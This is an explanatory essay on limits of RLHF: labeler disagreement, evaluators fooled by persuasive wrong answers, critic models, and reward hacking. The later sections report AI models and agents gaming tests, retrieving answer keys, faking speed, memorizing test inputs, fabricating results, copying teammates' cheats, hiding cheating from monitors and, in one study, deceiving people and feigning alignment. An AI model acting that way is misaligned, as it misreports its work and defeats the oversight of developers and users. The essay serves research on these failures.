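*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four judgments each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. The team counted a pair as contested if people preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. People strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

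The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. The most common ones that appeared in both datasets were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

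Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than labelers' mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text of the answers, and no one judged the same pair twice. A careless labeler might also pick the longer answer. Still, the table complicates the usual account of length bias, because a reward model that favors long answers may be giving some people what they want while annoying others.

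Standard reward models did not detect these disagreements, even when trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a model's scores for two responses could identify pairs that strongly divided people. The results ranged from 0.40 to 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A language model acting as judge was no better, picking a winner on MultiPref in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs on which people agreed.

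Labelers are also a narrow group. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models in late 2023, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated their replies. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Even with 100 people chosen at random, the order of the top ten models depended largely on chance.

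In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others. This rules out a majority favorite but doesn't suggest deep division, since chance alone would give 25%. More worryingly, in simulations where a sample of participants picked one model for everybody, samples of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those picked by representative samples. But these models suited non-white participants worse, which an average rating would not have shown.

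PRISM included only English speakers. The models were also instructed to keep replies under about 50 words, so the study can't show how people differ over long answers.

### Does the same person give the same answer twice?

A few PRISM participants happened to rate the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used these cases to look for ratings that didn't reflect a stable preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

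The team found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of these, 44 pairs were exact repeats. The team judged that 25 of the 44 involved text that gives people no reason for a preference, such as a greeting, and that another 14 involved text that could reasonably be judged by several standards. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

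PRISM participants rated up to four replies side by side, so a greeting may also have looked better or worse depending on the other replies shown. The scores would then be unstable even if the preference was real. The 25 cases are a share of the inconsistent ratings, not of all ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

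The less consistent half of the participants rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So inconsistency may bias the result as well as add noise. But part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent because the scale ends there. The team has not shown that filtering people this way produces a better reward model.

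Repeated labels also can't show whether people hold different values or just interpret the instructions differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will be consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though clearer instructions might resolve it.

### What each remedy costs

Distributional reward models give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each answer, and predicts that people will prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

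$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that people disagree about the answer. The team tested the idea on Anthropic's comparisons, which mix judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. On prompts written to trick an assistant into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A second distributional version, which predicts probabilities for a set of possible scores, did so 13% of the time when the researchers used the bottom of each answer's range as its score. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68%. Without that cautious scoring, it did worse than the standard model, at 32%.

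Caution can let a few strong objections rule out an answer that most people like. The spreads are also hard to measure. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that different averages and spreads can predict the same choices. For example, doubling every average and every spread leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. The paper's solution requires additional rough labels to set the scale. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, distributional models scored 0.55 to 0.65 at detecting strongly contested pairs, which is better than guessing but not very reliable.

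Other researchers propose replacing Borda count with a different voting rule. "Jackpot!" uses maximal lotteries, which choose an answer, at random if necessary, so that on average no alternative would beat the choice by majority vote. In the color example, this gives "blue" every time, so two people in five always get their last choice. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods that *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews, trains the model for the worst-off group. Developers then have to decide which groups to count, and improving results for one small group may make them worse for everyone else.

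A voting rule can also reward dishonesty. Under Borda count, two of the three people who prefer blue could make it win by pretending to like green more than red. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, mainly random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. With a 60/40 split, it would give answer A 60% of the time. But it doesn't combine people's rankings into a compromise, and a view held by one person in a thousand would determine one answer in a thousand, even if that view was very harmful.

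Personalization avoids having to pick a single winner by learning what each user prefers. But it requires data about every user, can make flattery worse, and doesn't settle cases where an answer affects other people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, also describes a less demanding option, estimating how reliable each labeler is. This reduces the influence of erratic labelers but still assumes that everyone shares one underlying ranking.

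Developers can also settle disagreements in advance by writing rules, such as when to refuse or when to ask what an ambiguous request means. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Writing down what each judgment should reward improved the labels that language models produced and helped avoid these conflicts.

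Rules are probably the most practical remedy for questions of style and policy, because they settle the question in a form that people can read and criticize. The drawback is that the rule writers' preferences replace the labelers'. A rule can also be bad, as when OpenAI's request for humility apparently taught InstructGPT to hedge. And a test may penalize a model for following a reasonable rule. WildBench, for example, is a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 WildBench prompts most likely to divide people. In the 21 cases where some models complied and others refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer every time.

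### Who had asked whose preferences count?

The 2017 paper did not raise the question of what to do when the people giving feedback disagree. Leike and his coauthors in 2018 and Irving and Askell in 2019 raised it but set it aside. In 2020, OpenAI's summarization team warned that where people might disagree about the right behavior, researchers' own labels should probably not be the standard, and that affected groups should help define what is good. The same year, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

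The InstructGPT paper of 2022 devoted a section to this problem. It acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of its contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, as well as those of the researchers who wrote their instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts. It also suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects them, but the team trained the model on pooled labels.

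Several people had asked whose preferences should count, but they had not worked out what the method would do with conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues published their theorem in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, but much of the mathematics already existed. They credit a 2014 paper by Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results linking preference learning to Borda count, though that paper did not consider hidden context.

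## What happens when evaluators cannot tell a right answer from a convincing one?

Even when a question has a right answer, an evaluator can approve a wrong one. In 2017, a robot hand fooled evaluators by only appearing to grasp an object, and in 2019 Irving and Askell predicted that evaluators would face wrong answers that sounded plausible. The problem then appeared in small models that answered reading questions and wrote short programs, with no evidence that they meant to deceive anyone. Christiano's 2018 example, a particle accelerator based on physics that no human understands, had suggested that the worst trouble would come with systems far beyond human ability.

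Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI described the mechanism in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (June 2022), two years before the main experiment. They warned that if evaluators don't check carefully, a model might learn to give answers that look good but have systematic flaws that exploit people's biases.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF can produce a misleading model when nobody is trying to make one. They trained open models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. For each task, they had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without telling them which were which.

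The first task used QuALITY, a reading test whose answer key comes from people with no time limit. The model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, chose one, and argued for it. The team ran RLHF twice. One run used a reward model trained on people's untimed judgments of such arguments, and the other used a reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but most people would need around 15 minutes to read all of it.

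In the second task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average. The ten evaluators were engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The team had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results matched evaluators' judgments fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

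| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the models' outputs more often after RLHF, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, evaluators did worse after RLHF than a coin toss would have.

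Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Evaluators were paid more for correct judgments, used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. When the team also trained models with correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

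Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. An argument might begin by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more believable. One answer included made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

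After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied more on running tests, and incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

A model can mislead evaluators without intending to. If a reward model gives higher scores to persuasive text, training makes persuasive text more common, whether or not the answer is right. Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. An earlier probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but the similar probe that Wen and colleagues used did little better than chance. Their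 model may have had no internal sign of deceiving anyone, or the probe may have been checking for the wrong sign.

### Did ordinary RLHF cause this?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the 2024 paper's code and experiments. They reported "major bugs" that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they say their counter-evidence is not comprehensive. They mainly conclude that the 2024 experiments provide little evidence about how much standard RLHF, using feedback from paid annotators, makes models misleading.

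The programming experiment has a more obvious limitation: its reward was a rule, not a model of human preferences. A policy rewarded for passing two easy tests will naturally learn to write programs that pass easy tests. The evaluators' mistakes are more informative. They had ten minutes and could run any test they liked, yet they accepted nearly half of the incorrect programs.

The time limits matter too. Evaluators were wrong about 40% of the time even before RLHF, and guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time, so their judgment was already weak before training could undermine it. The team did not test whether more time or skill would have helped. But much real feedback is hastier. Wen and colleagues point out that crowdsourced ratings often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on each.

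The experiments show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that people under time pressure can fail to notice. Researchers have not settled whether standard RLHF has this effect on production assistants, or how strong the effect is.

### Errors in a confident voice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides separate evidence that raters miss factual errors, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's RLHF code. The researchers gave several language models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously or assertively while summarizing news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked errors in the responses. The researchers also carefully checked a sample themselves, about 60 responses for each style.

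| Style | Responses in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Responses in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, and crowdworkers found the fewest in them. Cautious responses had fewer errors, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet crowdworkers found more errors in them. These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased, but a modest bias could hardly explain such a large gap for assertive responses.

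Low pay for each judgment may explain much of the crowdworkers' performance. They received £0.60 per pair of responses and typically earned over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error.

Crowdworkers also let one fault affect their judgment of others. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request.

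When a separate group of evaluators gave each response a single overall score, refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors mattered much less. More assertive responses got higher scores (a correlation of 0.68), but it's unclear whether assertiveness raised the scores or better responses just seemed more assertive. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model when their responses were rated equally good. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that RLHF caused the difference.

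### A second pair of eyes

One way to help evaluators is to give them a list of possible flaws. Saunders and colleagues trained models to critique summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers looked for flaws either alone or with eight model-written critiques, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

With the critiques, labelers found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but the team also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labelers found that flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

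This kind of help mainly corrects oversights, but labelers may also accept a bad criticism because it sounds reasonable. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of critiques from assisted labelers valid, compared with 73% from unassisted labelers. The proportion of bad criticism was about the same, but assisted labelers produced more criticism overall, both valid and invalid.

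Critiques also can't help with flaws that the model doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues compared their models' ability to detect flawed answers with their ability to explain the flaws. The models appeared to detect some flaws that they didn't describe, and there was no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models.

### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

OpenAI applied the idea to code two years later. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train a critic, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each one, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Knowing the bug made it much easier to tell a useful critique from one that only sounded expert.

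CriticGPT caught many more of these inserted bugs than human reviewers did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, so they were not rushed like the evaluators in the 2024 experiments on misleading answers. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and secondly because they lacked specialized knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

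The critic was also useful outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second labeler gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three in four of its warnings did not substantially change the rating.

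CriticGPT's own errors were nitpicks and invented bugs, both much more common than in human reviews. The number of problems a critique raises affects both kinds of error. The team generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r(\text{critique}) + \lambda \times (\text{number of passages criticized})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. A higher $\lambda$ selects longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and invent more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training.

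Suppose that 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug. The critic catches 16 of them but also invents a serious bug in 20 of the 80 sound programs (these numbers are made up). A labeler who believed every warning would mark down 20 good programs and 16 bad ones. If the false alarms tended to involve, say, unfamiliar libraries, RLHF would teach the policy to avoid those libraries.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them, and their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems. But the team did not train a policy on critic-assisted labels, because a full comparison would have been too expensive. It assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, and warned that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

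In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another approach, debate, in which a second model argues the other side. McAleese and colleagues cite experiments on QuALITY, a reading test, in which judges became more accurate when the debating models were more persuasive. Wen's team found persuasion harmful on the same test, but in their experiment the model had no opponent.

### Replacing the evaluator

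Developers can also have a model do the judging, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. This removes errors from fatigue and haste, as well as differences between labelers. Anyone can also read the principle and object to it.

The drawback of using one model as the judge is that its mistakes affect every label. A judge that shares its training data with the policy will probably share many of its false beliefs and approve the resulting errors. Averaging over many labels doesn't remove a mistake that appears in all of them.

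AI feedback should therefore work best when the evidence is in the answer itself. A judge can see whether a reply gives instructions for robbing a bank, but it can't tell whether a historical date is right unless it knows the date or can look it up. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues note that self-correction, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, has worked more clearly when the model gets additional information along the way.

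Detailed rubrics divide a judgment into separate criteria, such as accuracy, relevance and format. They help evaluators notice things they would otherwise skip, but can make them neglect anything not listed. Hosking and colleagues found that human raters who first checked responses for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than raters without a list did. A rubric that includes accuracy can therefore keep evaluators from undervaluing it. But a rubric doesn't give evaluators the knowledge or time to check a fact, and it can reward the wrong behavior, as the rubric for social harmony did by discouraging corrections.

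### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are especially hard to evaluate because no answer key exists and results may take months. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict experienced researchers' opinions of AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each.

At first the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, after which agreement reached 68% on judgments made with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

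For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimated that another researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models' scores went as low as about 41%, and none was clearly better or worse than chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

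The 77% agreement rate applies only to pairs chosen because the difference seemed clear, so it overstates how well people agree on proposals in general. It also doesn't show which proposals would have succeeded, since nobody carried them out. The schedule allowed about six minutes to score each proposal and another four to discuss it. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

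The models' mistakes also show the limits of rubrics. Adding the researchers' rubric to the prompt raised accuracy from 46% to 60% for Fable 5 and from 40% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.8, but Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 gained five points or less. The rubric included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But when two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on that criterion 42% of the time. Hiding the question raised accuracy on such pairs by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 of them. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

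Other tests compare a model's judgment with what happened later. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good research. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six leading models proposed and ranked experiments based on seven recent papers on language processing. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results.

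The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The models' first choices matched the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that the rankings were better than choosing whichever experiment the model had written first. This comparison also relies on AI judges, so it can't establish how good the experiments were by human standards.

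## Did the early success depend on short tasks?

The longest task in InstructGPT's training was writing one answer. In the 2023 comment comparing his old posts with what had happened, Paul Christiano wrote that in 2018 and 2019 he had mainly pictured training like that of AlphaZero or AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for board games and the video game StarCraft. He had expected reinforcement learning over long tasks to use the large majority of the computing power, and worried that it would make systems much more capable and harder to align. He said he had been wrong about this and called it his biggest update about alignment.

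He had not ruled out the alternative. By his account, forecasts he shared in the fall of 2018 gave a 7.5% chance that training on short tasks (under 5,000 words, judged by people or by cheap substitutes) would produce AI that transformed the world by 2028. They gave another 7.5% chance that such training would produce capable enough models by then but engineering problems would delay their effects by five to ten years.

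InstructGPT was very different from what Christiano mainly pictured. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned it with less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 originally, and each episode was a single answer.

A policy that only writes a short answer can raise its score by padding or flattery, but it can't tamper with the reward model. An agent that works for an hour with access to files can find an answer key, edit a test or skip a step that nobody checks, and training reinforces those actions if the final score is high. Long tasks are also harder to judge, because people may see the result without the hundreds of steps behind it. The conditions that most worried researchers before 2020 were therefore largely absent from InstructGPT's training.

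### Replacing the reward model with a test

Those conditions began to appear with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent one, in 2024. Much of their training uses verifiable rewards. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open model, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check:

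$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, v(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Here $v(x,y)$ might depend on whether answer $y$ matches a known solution or whether a program passes its unit tests. Because $v$ doesn't depend on labelers' preferences, this stage can't teach a model to flatter them. It can teach a model to pass a faulty test, but that problem comes from the test or how well the developer protects it, not from human feedback.

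*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such training in unusual detail. The company trained one model, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning and no human preferences. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers, and a program scored them for correctness and format. The algorithm, GRPO, then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

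$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

The value $A_i$ sets how strongly training makes answer $i$ more or less likely. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails, and format doesn't affect the reward. If four of the 16 answers pass, each of those four gets $A = 1.73$. If only one passes, it gets 3.87, so rare successes have a large effect. The formula doesn't depend on how an answer passed. When the only passing answer to a hard problem exploits a mistake in the test, training reinforces the exploit as strongly as it would reinforce a valid solution.

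DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and scored about 5.3 million answers, which would have been impractical with human judges. Answers could eventually be up to 65,536 tokens long. Accuracy on the AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.001$), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty could therefore slow the policy's movement but couldn't keep it close to its starting point. InstructGPT's penalty, by contrast, was always based on distance from the same supervised fine-tuned model.

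DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploited them in large-scale training. For the finished R1 model, it added preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, and warned that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. These preferences came from another DeepSeek model's judgments, not directly from people. DeepSeek's experience supports the older worry about optimizing hard against a learned reward. Developers could train for longer partly because they had found a reward that was harder to exploit.

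R1-Zero still wrote a single answer, though a very long one. Coding agents differ more from InstructGPT because they run commands, change files and get the results before they submit anything. Their developers usually combine several kinds of training, so it is rarely possible to tell from a finished agent's behavior which stage of training caused it.

### Agents that cheat on their tests

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and AI research tasks and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and METR's scoring software compared the program's output with a known answer that the software had already computed. The program retrieved that answer instead of doing the calculation. It also interfered with the timing, so that it appeared almost infinitely fast.

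METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems o3 eventually cheated in every run. On RE-Bench, the model could read the entire scoring function, which may have made cheating easier or suggested the idea. The problems were also harder. METR probably missed some attempts, since each of its two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

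The Pong agent that played endless rallies in 2017 had no way to know what its designers wanted, but ignorance is a less convincing explanation for o3's cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat had almost no effect. o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt described the work as scientific research with real-world consequences, although METR acknowledged that o3 could probably tell the scenario was contrived.

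METR thought its tests were more like the environments where developers use reinforcement learning to raise scores than like those where they use RLHF to teach models to follow instructions. On this view, o3 had learned to pursue high scores from automatic scoring and to follow instructions from human feedback, and METR's tasks brought out the first behavior. METR considered the cheating fairly harmless because it was easy to spot. It was more concerned that training might be rewarding models for pursuing scores against their users' wishes.

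Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made cheating easier to identify in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, then told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of a set based on repairs to large software projects, but only 2.9% of a similar set of short, self-contained problems, where it also had fewer tools.

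Cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On another set of short problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% under a stricter prompt with instructions to stop and explain any faulty test, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger projects, giving GPT-5 a way to ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. Some of the apparent cheating may therefore come from a tendency to finish the task when nobody has said that stopping is acceptable. METR told o3 not to cheat but didn't tell it what to do if it got stuck, which might explain why the instructions had so little effect.

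### Does reinforcement learning cause the cheating?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested whether models cheat when an honest solution exists, which impossible tasks don't show. It gave 13 models jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them. In another, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model, but instead made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file.

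| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | On harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, because they share a base model. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero cheated more than 20 times as often. Thaman considers this strong evidence that reinforcement learning and cheating are linked, but not a clean test of whether one causes the other. DeepSeek also didn't train R1-Zero to behave as an assistant, so the difference could come from reinforcement learning teaching R1-Zero to cheat or from other training teaching V3 not to.

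It is hard to attribute the cheating to reinforcement learning alone, because Claude Opus 4.5 was also trained with it and Thaman detected no cheating by that model on the standard tasks. The model also completed more of those tasks than any other (88.5%), so high capability evidently doesn't require frequent cheating.

Difficulty had a clearer effect. Honest solutions to the harder versions took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 for the standard ones, and every model cheated more often on the harder versions. Cheating also increased with the number of linked steps, most sharply at the fifth, which was the first step where agents couldn't check their own work against the grader's criteria. It changed little after that. Length may matter mainly because long tasks are more likely to include steps that agents can't check this way.

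Simple precautions also reduced cheating. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grading code and checked each step more strictly, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss of successful work.

Later benchmarks suggest that the problem persists. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents large programming projects with visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features. Every leading agent passed almost all the visible tests, but scores were lower on the hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Smaller models had larger gaps between the two scores, though the gaps reflect honest mistakes as well as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 coding environments so that software can detect when an agent uses one. It cites recent cases in which leading models exploited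 previously unknown weaknesses in their test environments.

### Does one cheat lead to others?

A developer can fix a faulty test if a model has learned only to exploit that test, but the problem is more serious if cheating changes how the model behaves elsewhere. Thaman describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In some later tests, the model also deceived people, pretended to share its developers' goals and took actions resembling sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. The study shows that learning to cheat can change a model's behavior elsewhere, but not that it usually does.

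Punishing visible cheating may also teach a model to hide it, which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found can happen with strong training against a monitor. Citing this work, METR prefers to use monitors to find loopholes, which developers can then close. If developers trained against the monitor instead, a fall in detected cheating could mean either that the model cheated less or that it hid its cheating better.

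In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined whether agents copy cheating from one another. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, mostly copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna working on *ImpossibleBench* problems with one faulty test. Agents were told not to cheat and to report a task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

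A reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second.

The cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents tested on the second followed the rules.

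Vaid tested released models without training them further, so the experiments show only the influence of what an agent has just read. Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of the cheating. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the test.

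### Early fears or exaggerated fears?

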